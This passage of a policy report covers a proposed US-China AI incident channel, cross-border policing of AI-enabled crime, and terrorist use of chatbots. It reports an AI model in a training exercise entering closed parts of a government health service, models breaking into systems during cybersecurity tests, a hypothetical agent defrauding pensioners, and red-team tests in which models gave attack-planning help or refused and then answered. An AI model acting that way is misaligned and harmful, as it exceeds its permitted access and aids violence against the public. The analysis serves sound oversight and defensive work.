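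Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for more coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. The next day, Bessent announced the leaders' agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither account mentions the incident channel or a session of the dialogue. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on "minimum guardrails", but BigGo is a news aggregator, and the phrase appears in neither Xinhua's account nor Bessent's.

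On 24 November, a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still said the dialogue was scheduled for that month. The leaders' meeting took place, but there is no public evidence that the promised dialogue did, or that officials settled how the channel would work. Officials may have met privately. The table compares what the two governments had made public by early December with one workable arrangement.

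| Question | Public answer | A workable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which incidents count? | "Serious" ones involving a country's own models, according to Bessent | Any AI incident that has harmed the other country's infrastructure, or plausibly could |
| Who answers? | None | A desk in each capital, staffed day and night, with interpreters |
| How fast? | Promptly | A first notice within four hours, marked as unconfirmed |
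| What follows? | None | An acknowledgement within an hour and an update within a day |
| What if one side stays silent? | None | The other may ask a direct question and is owed a reply, even if it is "we don't know yet" |

The channel Bessent described would not cover much of the hypothetical case. The agents in that case did most of their work with a Chinese model that anyone can download, and the criminals live in a third country. The Chinese government would probably know nothing about it until somebody asked. The channel would help more if it carried questions and warnings from the victim's government as well as admissions from the developer's government.

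### The case for the channel and its critics

The channel would be most useful after an accident. In June 2026 an OpenAI model in an internal training exercise entered parts of an Australian government health statistics service that were closed to the public. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached records about individual patients. If the service had been Chinese, officials in Beijing might well have taken the intrusion by an American company's model for espionage. A call within hours, explaining that the model was in a training exercise and that the company had stopped it, could prevent retaliation.

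Christopher LaRoche made a similar argument in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, according to EconoTimes. He pointed to Cold War crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow and warned that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical event for an attack. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the two governments only have to accept that they are both vulnerable and don't need to trust each other first.

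A fair objection to early warnings is that most will be wrong. Suppose 100 incidents a year look serious in the first four hours, but only five turn out to be. If a government reports all 100, the countries it warns will soon stop treating its reports as urgent. If it waits a day to be sure, its warning will come too late for an attack that takes three hours. Marking first notices as unconfirmed and promptly withdrawing mistaken ones would help, but governments would still have to choose a threshold for reporting, and they should expect to adjust it after the first year.

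The problem is harder when a government is itself responsible for an attack, because it won't report its own operation and its silence is difficult to interpret. Suppose 30 percent of serious attacks from one country are the work of its government, and that the government would warn the other side of half the remaining attacks. If no warning comes, the chance that the government was responsible rises to 46 percent. That may be enough to increase suspicion, but it isn't enough to justify retaliation. If a guilty government starts sending false warnings about half of its own attacks, the other side can no longer infer anything from whether it receives a warning.

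Earlier hotlines have a mixed record. Lim and Kok recall that in 1999, after American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. In October 2016, the United States used a cyber incident hotline to warn Russia against interfering in the American election. Russia received the message but continued to deny that it had interfered, which shows that a hotline can deliver an accusation without getting an honest answer.

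Warnings can also give away intelligence. If the United States told China which flaw an AI agent had used, China could use it to attack systems that nobody had patched yet, and the United States could do the same with a warning from China. Since 2021 China has required companies to report flaws in their products to a government ministry within two days, and American agencies sometimes keep flaws secret for their own use. First notices should therefore give the time, the sector affected, the effects and what the sender has stopped, but not how the attack worked. National response teams can exchange the technical details once a patch exists. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution similarly suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive.

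These objections are good reasons to expect little from the channel during a deliberate attack by either government. They are much weaker when applied to accidents and to crimes that neither government wants, and the channel would cost very little to run. Its main practical weakness may be domestic reporting, because a government can only pass on what it knows. Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies told Lim and Kok that he doubts the governments would use the channel effectively, and the two reporters note that it leaves out private companies. Those companies usually learn of an incident first. Since November 2025, China has required operators of its critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents within an hour. The American developer in the invented case has no comparable duty, so Washington might learn of the account from the news.

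Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, which gives them another chance to settle the details. Germany, where both companies in the hypothetical case have their headquarters, is not part of the channel. Its government would hear of a warning only if Washington or Beijing chose to pass it on.

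## Investigating AI-enabled crime across borders

A warning can limit an attack, but police still have to catch the attackers. The gang that broke into the hypothetical German bank lives in one country, rents servers in a second and has an AI account in a third. German detectives can't make searches or arrests in those countries, so the case depends on foreign police and courts, and on evidence that may exist for only a few weeks.

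### What criminals use AI for

The table draws on two broad assessments published in spring 2026, INTERPOL's *Global Financial Fraud Threat Assessment* and Europol's *The evolving threat landscape*. INTERPOL connects the police of 196 countries, and Europol supports police in the European Union.

| Crime | How criminals use AI |
|---|---|
| Fraud | Chatbots win victims' trust; voice bots screen thousands of people and pass the promising ones to a human |
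| Impersonation | Voice clones imitate company directors; software mixes real and invented details into new identities |
| Extortion | Gangs threaten to publish fake sexual images, or send relatives fake pictures of a kidnapping |
| Intrusion | Models help write code and assemble new ransomware from older versions that have leaked |

INTERPOL and Europol disagree about how much criminal work AI agents now do on their own. INTERPOL wrote in March that agents can plan and carry out entire fraud schemes by themselves, citing a 2025 Anthropic report as its example. A month later Europol described agents as "a developing driver for crime" and reported that fraudsters were using generative AI for tasks such as personalising messages, impersonating bank staff, and writing code and call scripts. Europol's description probably fits ordinary fraud better. For intrusion, the ARTEX attacks that began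 that summer have moved the evidence towards INTERPOL's view.

### Is AI-enhanced fraud 4.5 times as profitable?

When INTERPOL (2026) announced its assessment, it led with the claim that AI-enhanced fraud is 4.5 times more profitable than traditional methods. The assessment's only source for the number is a blog post on cryptocurrency scams by Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments and sells its data to police forces and banks.

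In January, Chainalysis's head of cyber threat intelligence explained the company's method to a US Senate committee (Burns Koven, 2026, *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven*). Chainalysis looked for scams that had visibly paid Chinese vendors of AI tools in cryptocurrency. Those scams took in an average of $3.2 million each, about 4.5 times the $719,000 average for the rest.

That ratio compares revenue, not profit, and nobody has published the gangs' real costs. For example, if the AI-using gang spent $2.2 million on staff, tools and money laundering and the other gang spent $319,000, they would keep $1 million and $400,000 respectively, making the AI-using gang only 2.5 times as profitable.

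The comparison also can't show that AI caused the difference, because large gangs are more likely to buy AI tools. According to the same testimony, scams using phishing kits are 688 times "more effective in dollar terms" than regular scams. A kit is very unlikely to multiply a gang's income by 688, so such ratios probably reflect how big the buyers already were. The comparison could also understate AI's effect. Burns Koven says many scammers buy AI through ordinary payment channels, so the group without visible payments must include some AI users.

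The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* reports that the higher revenue came with about nine times as many transfers a day. Median daily revenue was also about nine times as high, at $4,838 against $518, so the AI-linked scams seem to have received roughly the same amount per transfer, about $135. This fits the idea that AI lets a gang handle more victims at once, but it is weak evidence that AI makes each victim pay more. Stated accurately, the claim is that cryptocurrency scams with visible payments to AI vendors took in 4.5 times as much as other cryptocurrency scams.

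### A case from theft to extradition

Suppose the agents copied some of the German bank's emails before the bank's software isolated the machines. Four days later, the gang clones a bank manager's voice and uses it to persuade a customer, a machine-tool maker, to move €2 million to a "safe" account.

| Days after the break-in | What happens | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | The gang receives the €2 million | The victim doesn't notice until the next morning |
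| 5 | The victim's bank and the police ask the receiving bank to freeze the money | €900,000 has already become cryptocurrency |
| 6 | Police ask for a copy of a server that the gang rented | Two companies have sublet it, so finding the right one takes a week |
| 13 | The server's files identify an account with an American AI developer; police ask the developer to preserve its logs | The account is in a false name |
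| 40 | Germany sends a formal request for the logs | A US judge has to approve it |
| 340 | The logs arrive | They show where the user logged in, but those addresses belong to other people |
| 400 | A cryptocurrency exchange identifies the customer who cashed out | The exchange is in another country, which needs its own request |
| 450 | Police abroad arrest the suspect | An INTERPOL notice isn't an arrest warrant, and each country decides how to treat it |
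| 700 | The suspect arrives in Germany | A court first has to find that the act is a crime in both countries |

Freezing the money is the most urgent step, because it may be the only one that helps the victim. INTERPOL's stop-payment service, I-GRIP, handled more than 1,000 requests a year in 2024 and 2025. INTERPOL also says it supported over 1,500 fraud cases in which victims reported losing $1.1 billion, but it doesn't say how much they got back.

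Most cryptocurrency moves on public ledgers, which makes it easier to trace. Burns Koven says one identified payment can lead investigators to hundreds of other victims. Europol is less optimistic because criminals use currencies that conceal the sender and services that move money between ledgers in moments. Investigators usually learn a name only when someone exchanges the cryptocurrency for ordinary money at a company that checks its customers' identities.

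The login IP addresses are hard to trace to a gang because gangs route their traffic through hacked devices in ordinary homes. An address in the logs might lead to a family in Spain with an old router. If police have to follow three such links one after another, and each formal request takes ten months, the requests take two and a half years in total.

The AI logs may still be the best evidence in the case, because they record the gang's instructions, which show what a person wanted. But the agents did most of their work with an open-weight model, and its developer has no logs of that work. Those instructions may exist only on the gang's own computers, so police need to seize those computers before anyone can wipe them.

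### When the logs expire first

Mutual legal assistance is the formal procedure by which one state asks another for evidence in a criminal case. A German prosecutor's request for data held by an American company, for example, passes through justice officials in both countries to an American prosecutor, who asks a judge to order the company to hand it over. In 2013, a review group appointed by President Obama estimated that requests to the United States took about ten months on average. The estimate is old, but the procedure has changed little since.

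Suppose the AI developer deletes its logs after 30 days, as Anthropic does with customers' Fable data. The next table shows when German police would get an answer through each route if they sent a request on day 13.

| Route | Answer arrives | Would it produce the gang's instructions? |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency disclosure | Day 13 or 14 | Only if the developer believes that someone may die or suffer serious injury |
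| EU production order | Day 23 | Yes, if EU law covers the developer and US law lets it comply |
| Mutual legal assistance | Day 313 | No, unless someone had the logs preserved before day 30 |

A preservation request solves most of this problem. It requires the company to keep a copy of the data without handing it over, and police can send it through a network of contact points available day and night. But police have to find the account in time. If they had found it on day 31, no request would have produced anything. Europol says this often happens, and wants companies to keep similar data for similar periods. Longer retention increases the risk to everyone else, because a company that keeps every customer's conversations for a year has much more for an intruder to steal.

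Emergency disclosure is fast because it doesn't need a judge's approval. US law allows, but does not require, a company to hand over data immediately if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. The gang's attempts to enter the power company's control network might qualify if a blackout would endanger hospital patients, but the theft of €2 million would not. Companies also have to check who is asking, since hackers posing as police tricked Apple and Meta into releasing customers' data in 2021, and voice cloning will make such tricks easier.

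Since August 2026, an EU regulation has let prosecutors send production orders directly to the European representative of a company that offers services in the EU. The company normally has ten days to reply, or eight hours in an emergency, such as a threat to critical infrastructure that puts people in immediate danger. But an AI developer could argue that the regulation doesn't cover its service, and American law may forbid the developer from giving the content of conversations to a foreign government. German police would be wise to send the preservation request and start the slow procedure anyway.

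### Two cybercrime treaties

The Council of Europe's Budapest Convention has been the main cybercrime treaty since 2001. Its second protocol, which opened for signature in 2022, would speed up access to evidence. The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which Russia first proposed, opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025.

| | Budapest Convention and second protocol | UN convention |
|---|---|---|
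| Offences | Hacking, interception, damage to data or systems, computer fraud and forgery, child abuse images, copyright infringement | Mostly the same, without copyright; adds grooming children, sharing intimate images without consent, and laundering the proceeds |
| Evidence powers | Preservation, orders to produce data, searches and interception; the protocol adds direct requests to foreign companies for account details | Similar to the 2001 convention, without the direct requests |
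| Help with other crimes | Any crime with electronic evidence | Crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years |
| Safeguards | Proportionality and independent supervision; the protocol adds detailed data protection rules | Proportionality and review under each state's own law; states may refuse requests that aim to punish political opinions |
| Needed to take effect | Convention in force since 2004; protocol needs five ratifications | 40 ratifications, then 90 days |

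About 80 states belong to the Budapest Convention, including the United States, Japan and most of Europe, but not Russia or China. By mid-2025 only Japan and Serbia had ratified its second protocol, so investigators should check the Council of Europe's current list before relying on the protocol.

A Russian prosecution official said that 95 countries had signed the UN convention by 8 October 2026, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik Việt Nam (*95 quốc gia đã ký Công ước LHQ về tội phạm mạng*, 2026). Indonesia had signed about two weeks earlier (Lai, *Indonesia signs UN treaty to combat, prevent cybercrime*, 2026). But a signature only shows that a government intends to join, so the 95 signatures don't count towards the 40 ratifications. In late September a Vietnamese deputy foreign minister was still urging states to speed up (Báo Pháp Luật Việt Nam, *Việt Nam kêu gọi các quốc gia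 thành viên LHQ đẩy nhanh*, 2026). Russia had yet to submit the treaty to its parliament, but planned to do so by the end of 2026 and to ratify it with reservations.

### The human rights dispute

Human rights groups fear that governments will use the UN convention to pursue critics abroad. Each state decides which crimes carry four years in prison, and in some states those include insulting the ruler or same-sex relationships. Such a state could request a journalist's messages from another state by describing the case as a serious crime. Critics of the convention add that its safeguards depend heavily on domestic law, which is weakest where people most need protection. Security researchers also worry that prosecutors could treat their testing as illegal access.

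Supporters reply that the treaty lets a state refuse a request if it has good reason to think the purpose is political. They also argue that scams reach every country, including the many outside the Budapest Convention. Agusman and Rosandry (2026), in *Indonesia can't afford to sit out the first cybercrime treaty*, urge Indonesia to ratify before "borderless syndicates" outpace the law. Russia also didn't get the treaty it wanted. According to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism,’ ‘subversion’*, Russia had asked for offences such as "discrediting the authorities" but got a text about hacking and fraud.

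The Budapest Convention's help with other crimes is broader than the UN convention's, since it has no four-year minimum. The UN convention is more dangerous because its wider membership will probably include more governments that jail their critics. The right to refuse a request is valuable, but it works only if an official notices that the request is political. Overworked officials may see a fraud charge and approve it. States that ratify the UN convention should therefore have a judge review the facts behind each request, and should tell the person concerned once secrecy is no longer necessary.

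Outside scrutiny would help too, but states haven't agreed to allow much of it. In January 2026 they failed to agree on rules for civil society's role in the meetings that will oversee the treaty, according to *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026). One proposal would restrict references to the situation in particular countries, so an organisation could discuss abuse of the treaty in general but might have to avoid naming the government responsible.

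The list of offences may also grow. A UN meeting in January 2027 will consider negotiating a protocol to the treaty. In *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, Propp (2026) sees this as another opening for Russia's "information control agenda". The risk is real but not immediate, because the treaty needs 60 parties before they can consider adopting a protocol. A protocol would also bind only the states that joined it.

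### Crimes by an AI agent

Neither treaty has rules written for AI agents, but both cover the ordinary case, in which a person directs an agent to commit the crime. They define offences by what someone does to a computer or its data, whatever tool they use. If a criminal uses an agent to break into a bank's computers, the criminal has committed illegal access, just as if they had typed the commands themselves.

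Prosecution is harder when nobody told the agent to commit a crime, because both treaties require states to punish acts committed "intentionally". Suppose a man tells an agent to make as much money as it can, and it defrauds 50 pensioners. Prosecutors would have to prove that he intended the fraud or, in some countries, that he knew it was likely and accepted it. The agent's logs could be decisive evidence, for example if they show that the agent reported its plan and he told it to continue.

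Intent is even harder to find in the break-ins during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, because the testers believed the models were in a simulation. It isn't clear that a company would be liable either, because the Budapest Convention makes a company liable for poor supervision only when a person under its authority commits an offence for its benefit. A state could make it a crime to run a dangerous agent recklessly. Its police could then use the Budapest Convention to get evidence from abroad, and also the UN convention if the maximum sentence were at least four years. Extradition would remain difficult until other states had similar laws.

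### Judging police operations by their results

Operation Synergia III, which INTERPOL coordinated from July 2025 to January 2026, shows why headline totals should be read carefully. According to INTERPOL's *45,000 malicious IP addresses taken down in international cyber operation* (2026), police from 72 countries and territories arrested 94 people, seized 212 devices and servers, and took down more than 45,000 malicious IP addresses and servers. Another 110 people were still under investigation.

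Bangladesh made 40 of the arrests, Togo made 10, and the other 70 participants made 44 in total. The figure of 45,000 addresses is hard to interpret because a criminal can often rent a replacement within minutes. The announcement also omits how many addresses investigators tried to take down. In the previous round, in 2024, police took down 76 percent of about 30,000 suspicious addresses (INTERPOL, 2024).

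Other operations aimed more at people and money. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese-Funded Interpol Cybercrime Crackdown Leads to 5,800 Arrests* (2026) reports that Operation First Light ran in 97 countries and territories from 15 January to 30 April, with funding from China's Ministry of Public Security. Police intercepted $293 million, according to INTERPOL's *Over 5,800 arrests, USD 293 million intercepted in global fraud bust*. INTERPOL also cites an estimate of $442 billion in worldwide fraud losses for 2025. At that rate, criminals took about $128 billion during the operation, more than 400 times what police intercepted.

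Arrest totals don't distinguish the head of a scam compound from a trafficked worker forced to make calls. INTERPOL admits that the leaders remain hard to identify because they hide behind intermediaries and shell companies. In March 2026 it announced Operation Shadow Storm, a task force funded by Britain's Home Office, to trace the money behind scam centres and the centres' links to hacking and human trafficking. INTERPOL hadn't published any results by early December. The best evidence of success would be convictions of leaders, money returned to victims, and lower losses a year later.

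### Do takedowns last?

Europol's assessment covers the first four cases below, and Burns Koven's testimony the fifth.

| Target | What the authorities did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| LockBit, a ransomware group | Took down its systems in 2024 | It tried several times to return in 2025, with limited success |
| Phobos and 8Base, linked ransomware groups | Arrested four Russians | Their activity declined in 2025 |
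| NoName057(16), a pro-Russian group that floods websites with traffic | Disrupted more than 100 servers in July 2025 | It recovered quickly |
| Archetyp, a drug market on the dark web | Arrested its administrator in June 2025 | A new market opened in July and had 63,979 listings by the end of November |
| Huione, a marketplace for scam services | The US cut it off from the dollar system; Telegram removed some of its accounts | Its vendors carried on elsewhere |

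Five cases are too few to establish a pattern, but ransomware groups may be easier to damage permanently than markets because they depend on trust. A group's partners give it part of each ransom and rely on it to protect their identities, so they may leave if police have been inside its systems. Sellers on a market can move to another one. Police action doesn't fully explain LockBit's decline, though, because someone also leaked its internal data in May 2025.

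A short interruption can still be worthwhile. Europol links NoName057(16) to 73 attacks a day, so taking the group offline for three weeks would prevent about 1,500. During the Phobos operation, police warned more than 400 companies about current or imminent attacks, and those warnings were useful whether or not the gang came back.

AI may shorten the effect of future takedowns. Europol reports that leaked code and AI tools already help criminals build their own ransomware and rebrand faster. If AI cut a gang's rebuilding time from three months to three weeks, police would have to act about four times as often for the same benefit.

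### Safe havens, hired criminals and overstretched police

Criminals are safest in countries that won't extradite them. Russia's constitution, for example, forbids the extradition of Russian citizens. Treaties often require a state that refuses extradition because of the suspect's nationality to consider prosecuting the suspect itself, but they can't make it pursue the case seriously. The operation against NoName057(16), whose core members were in Russia, led to nine arrest warrants, but police could carry out only two. Even a large international operation can leave out countries that matter to a case. INTERPOL's list of the 72 participants in Synergia III doesn't include Germany, the United States, Russia or mainland China.

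Europol says that states also use criminal networks as proxies for data theft, ransomware and attacks that disrupt websites. Some of the criminals don't know who their client is, while others work under coercion or in return for protection from prosecution. Asking such a state for help may warn the suspects. Police can instead seize servers in cooperative countries, freeze assets and wait for the suspects to travel. The four Russians in the Phobos case were arrested in Thailand.

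Many other countries want to help but lack the means. INTERPOL's 2026 assessment of Africa found fragmented laws and "alarmingly low" readiness for AI among police forces. OCCRP's *AI Fuels 55% of African Cybercrimes as Losses Top $480 Million* reports from the same assessment that cybercrime losses rose from $192 million to $484 million. The 55 percent in the title is uncertain because it draws on a survey of authorities that are often poorly equipped to recognise AI. The size of the survey is also unclear, because INTERPOL says 36 countries took part and OCCRP says 26.

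When police in one country lack staff or equipment, investigations in other countries can stall. If a police unit can answer 120 foreign requests a year and receives 200, its backlog grows by 80 a year, and the German prosecutor's request may wait behind hundreds of others. Richer countries could pay for more investigators and forensic equipment in these units, which would probably help the German case more than another treaty signature. They should also combine related requests and ask only for evidence that a court will need.

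## Countering extremist and terrorist uses of AI

In terrorism cases, police want to step in before anyone dies, whereas they usually start investigating a fraud after the money has gone. They therefore often have to judge people by what they have read, written or asked a chatbot. Online platforms and AI developers hold most of that evidence, so much of the early work falls to them.

### Documented uses and feared ones

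| Use | Documented so far | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Propaganda and translation | Jihadist and far-right networks publish AI-made images, videos and translations | Strong on use, because the material is public; weak on its effect |
| Planning | Attackers and plotters consulted chatbots | Good on use; weak on whether the advice mattered |
| Help with weapons | Many models answer some dangerous questions in tests; former fighters describe using such answers | Good on what models will say; limited on real attacks |
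| Recruitment by chatbot | Ordinary chatbots have encouraged people with violent plans | A few cases, and little sign of chatbots that extremists run themselves |
| Fundraising | Criminals use fake faces to pass identity checks | Mostly a forecast where terrorists are concerned |

For three or four years, groups such as Islamic State and al-Qaeda used AI mainly for propaganda, according to the German broadcaster DW. Translation may help them most, because a group with no Bengali speaker can now publish in Bengali. But GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, found that extremists had been relatively slow to adopt generative AI, partly because it had brought them limited benefits. Researchers can count AI-made posters, but it is far harder to measure how many people the posters persuaded.

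Using AI to plan attacks became more common in 2025. Small Wars Journal (2025), drawing on a database of that year's plots, found that people used AI to learn, to picture an attack and to refine their plans in conversation. *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* (2026), from ICCT, a research centre in The Hague, counts at least eleven plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025. *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), from the London nonprofit Tech Against Terrorism, reports more than 30 public cases, which it links to more than 70 deaths. Tech Against Terrorism's tracker isn't limited to those two continents, and it includes mass violence as well as terrorism.

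A death linked to AI was not necessarily caused by it. If an attacker asks a chatbot for information he could have found in a library, his victims still count towards the 70. Some lists also define AI assistance loosely. A working group of the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT, 2025) includes the New Orleans attack of January 2025 among those that reportedly involved AI in planning, but its source is a news story about the attacker's smart glasses.

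The most serious claims concern organised groups. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports Tech Against Terrorism's finding that an al-Qaeda-aligned cell used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before the deadly explosion at the Red Fort in New Delhi in November 2025. Tech Against Terrorism also runs the tracker, so the two are not independent sources. Separately, the Cambridge researcher Antonia Juelich conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram and a rival faction, Islamic State West Africa Province, according to Ingram's *the handler was the app*. Citing her study, ICCT reports that militants used chatbots to improve their explosives and tactics, and that jihadist groups trained regional affiliates in AI. This is the best available evidence that terrorist organisations use AI routinely, but former fighters can't reliably say whether a weapon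 worked better because of a chatbot or because its maker had had more practice.

Tests show more clearly what models will say. *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* (Meyer, 2026) reported in November 2026 that federal investigators posing as ordinary users had got help planning such attacks from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. There was no real plot, and a written plan is far from enough to cause a blackout.

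Tech Against Terrorism put almost 2,500 questions to 27 models. About a third of the responses gave usable help beyond what a web search easily finds. Full refusals made up 57 percent of responses, and another 15 percent began with a refusal but then answered anyway. The models refused about 80 percent of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about some other weapons. Two open models with their safeguards removed complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests. The testers used single questions in English and covered 26 of the 151 uses on their list, so a patient attacker might get more help. But an attacker with a useful answer would still need materials and skill, and would still have to avoid arrest.

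CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026) reports that by October the organisation had tested more than 130 models, and three in five had failed. A model fails if it gives one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject or scores below 90 out of 100. A model that refused 399 of 400 requests on such subjects but fully answered the other would therefore fail. The standard is defensible if a single answer could be enough to enable an attack, but the failure rate doesn't mean that three in five models usually help terrorists.

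There is much less evidence of recruitment by chatbot. Britain's reviewer of terrorism legislation, Jonathan Hall, warned that terrorists might use chatbots to radicalise people, but GNET questioned his evidence. The GIFCT working group considers AI less commonly used for recruitment than for planning or radicalisation. It is concerned about companion chatbots that build an emotional attachment, isolate a vulnerable person and keep reinforcing harmful views.

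An analysis on The Republic of Agora (2026) reports that criminals have used deepfakes to try to pass identity checks at financial companies, and suggests that terrorist financiers could do the same. Some armed groups already raise money through ordinary fraud, so using deepfakes would be a small change for them, but there is little public evidence that they have done so.

### What courts have established

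The clearest court case involves a companion chatbot that was not built by extremists. On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had told the chatbot what he intended to do, and it replied "that's very wise", according to The Algemeiner's *AI Apps Like ChatGPT Have Created ‘New Era of Terrorism,’ Study Reveals* (2025). He pleaded guilty, and in 2023 a London court sentenced him to nine years for offences including one under the Treason Act. The messages prove that the chatbot encouraged him but not that it gave him the idea, since he had applied for jobs that might bring him near the royal family before he began talking to it.

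Few of the 2025 attacks will produce a comparable record, because the attackers died. The man who blew up a vehicle in Las Vegas shot himself, so no defence lawyer could challenge police statements about his use of ChatGPT. The Palm Springs bomber died in his own explosion, and his alleged accomplice died in custody before trial. In August 2026, Canadian police arrested a Montreal teenager whom they suspect of planning a school attack with the help of AI, but this is still unproven.

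Retellings can also exaggerate a case. The study covered by The Algemeiner says the man accused of starting a deadly California fire in January 2025 used ChatGPT "to plan the arson". According to the federal complaint, however, he had generated pictures of a burning city months earlier and, around the time of the fire, asked the chatbot about blame for a fire caused by a cigarette. Prosecutors can use these exchanges as evidence of his state of mind, but they aren't planning advice.

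### Matching the fingerprints of known material

Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded GIFCT in 2017 so that material one company removed wouldn't reappear on the others' platforms. GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2024* names its hash-sharing database as a core tool. A hash is a digital fingerprint, a short string of numbers computed from a file. When a member finds a video of an execution, for example, it adds the video's hash to the database. Other members hash their users' uploads and look for matches. Members don't need to exchange the video or the uploader's name, and each decides for itself what to do about a match.

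An ordinary hash changes completely if one pixel changes. Platforms therefore use perceptual hashes, which change only a little when the picture changes slightly. PDQ, which Facebook published in 2019, converts a picture's rough pattern of light and dark into 256 ones and zeros. A compressed copy might differ from the original in 10 of the 256 positions, while two unrelated pictures differ in about 128. A common rule is to declare a match when 31 or fewer positions differ.

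Heavy editing defeated this method long before generative AI. After a gunman livestreamed his murders at Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019, Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies in 24 hours and found more than 800 visually distinct versions, which people had made by hand. ICCT points out that extremists can use generative AI to change the hash of their propaganda. A poster that a model generates from scratch is even harder to catch because it has no known original, so its hash will be about as far from every hash in the database as an unrelated photograph's.

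Loosening the rule doesn't solve this. Suppose each position in the hashes of two unrelated pictures is equally likely to match or differ. If the rule allowed 100 positions to differ instead of 31, an innocent picture would have about a 0.03 percent chance of matching any one entry. It would match about 29 entries in a database of 100,000.

Companies instead use classifiers, which are models that classify pictures or text by meaning. Companies also look at behaviour, such as 50 new accounts posting the same link within a minute. AI developers can filter requests and check outputs before the user receives them. All of these methods make mistakes that matching mostly avoids. A classifier may detect a new Islamic State poster but also remove a news report that shows it. The limits listed by the GIFCT working group include weak coverage of some languages and regions, wrongly removed speech and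 a lack of staff at small companies.

Fast human cooperation also helps. GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026) reports that the forum activated its incident response system, which coordinates member companies after an attack, 14 times that year. Seven companies, including Anthropic, joined the forum in 2025. Matching content against known propaganda is still worth doing, because most people who spread propaganda copy it rather than make their own.

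### How a developer finds a dangerous user

A chatbot developer has to look for danger in conversations that nobody else has seen, and OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company does this. Automated systems scan for warning signs, and trained staff read the flagged conversations in context. The staff can dismiss the alert, close the account or pass the case on for a deeper investigation. OpenAI tells the police when it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

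In June 2025, after this kind of review, OpenAI staff closed an account that the company's software had flagged but decided not to tell the police. OpenAI has since reversed that decision in principle. The following February, the 18-year-old who had used the account killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, according to police cited in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

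In a letter to a Canadian minister, OpenAI's policy chief O'Leary (2026) wrote that reviewers had seen no credible and imminent planning. OpenAI had since relaxed its criteria so that a user need not mention a target, a method and a time, and it would have referred the account under the new criteria. O'Leary also disclosed that the attacker had opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after the attacker's name became public. Closing an account stops the user from getting help through it, but it can also leave the company unable to monitor someone who is still dangerous.

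### A thousand false alerts for every true one

Plotters are extremely rare, and the company has to pick out their accounts from all the others before it can call the police. This is harder than it seems in hindsight, when people are looking at one killer's account.

Suppose a service has 100 million users, 100 of whom are planning an attack. Its detector catches 99 percent of the plotters and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else. The detector would produce 99 true alerts and about 100,000 false ones, so about one alert in a thousand would be correct. Later stages can improve those odds, as the next table shows using invented but generous success rates.

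| Stage | Plotters remaining | Innocent users remaining | Chance that a remaining user is a plotter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 100 | 99,999,900 | 1 in a million |
| Detector | 99 | About 100,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Reviewers, who keep 90% of plotters and 1% of others | 89 | About 1,000 | About 1 in 12 |
| Investigators, who keep 90% of plotters and 5% of others | 80 | About 50 | About 3 in 5 |

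Even in this case, the process refers 50 innocent people to the police and misses 20 plotters. Real results would probably be worse, because the stages tend to make the same mistakes. If the detector mistakes a crime novelist for a plotter, the reviewer may well do the same. If reviewers passed on 10 percent of the innocent users they saw instead of 1 percent, investigators would have about 10,000 innocent people to look into.

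The example also shows that better technology would help most by reducing false alarms. Halving the false alarm rate would spare 50,000 people from having a stranger read their conversations, while halving the number of plotters the detector misses would catch only 0.5 more plotters on average.

Reviewing 100,000 alerts is feasible. At ten minutes each, they take about 16,700 hours, or roughly ten full-time reviewers for a year. Reviewing them quickly enough is harder, because with a backlog of a few weeks, reviewers would read an alert about an attack planned for Saturday too late to help prevent it. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that could not keep up with the disturbing messages it had to read.

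### When to tell the police

No company should send raw alerts to the police, who would have to visit a thousand homes to find one plotter. Visits also do harm, particularly when armed officers meet someone in a mental health crisis. After a reviewer has read the conversation, the threshold for telling the police should depend on how soon an attack might happen. If it may be hours away, checking on 12 people to stop one is probably justified. If nothing suggests urgency, the company can preserve the records and investigate further. In either case it should tell the police how confident it is, so that they don't mistake a 1-in-12 suspicion for proof.

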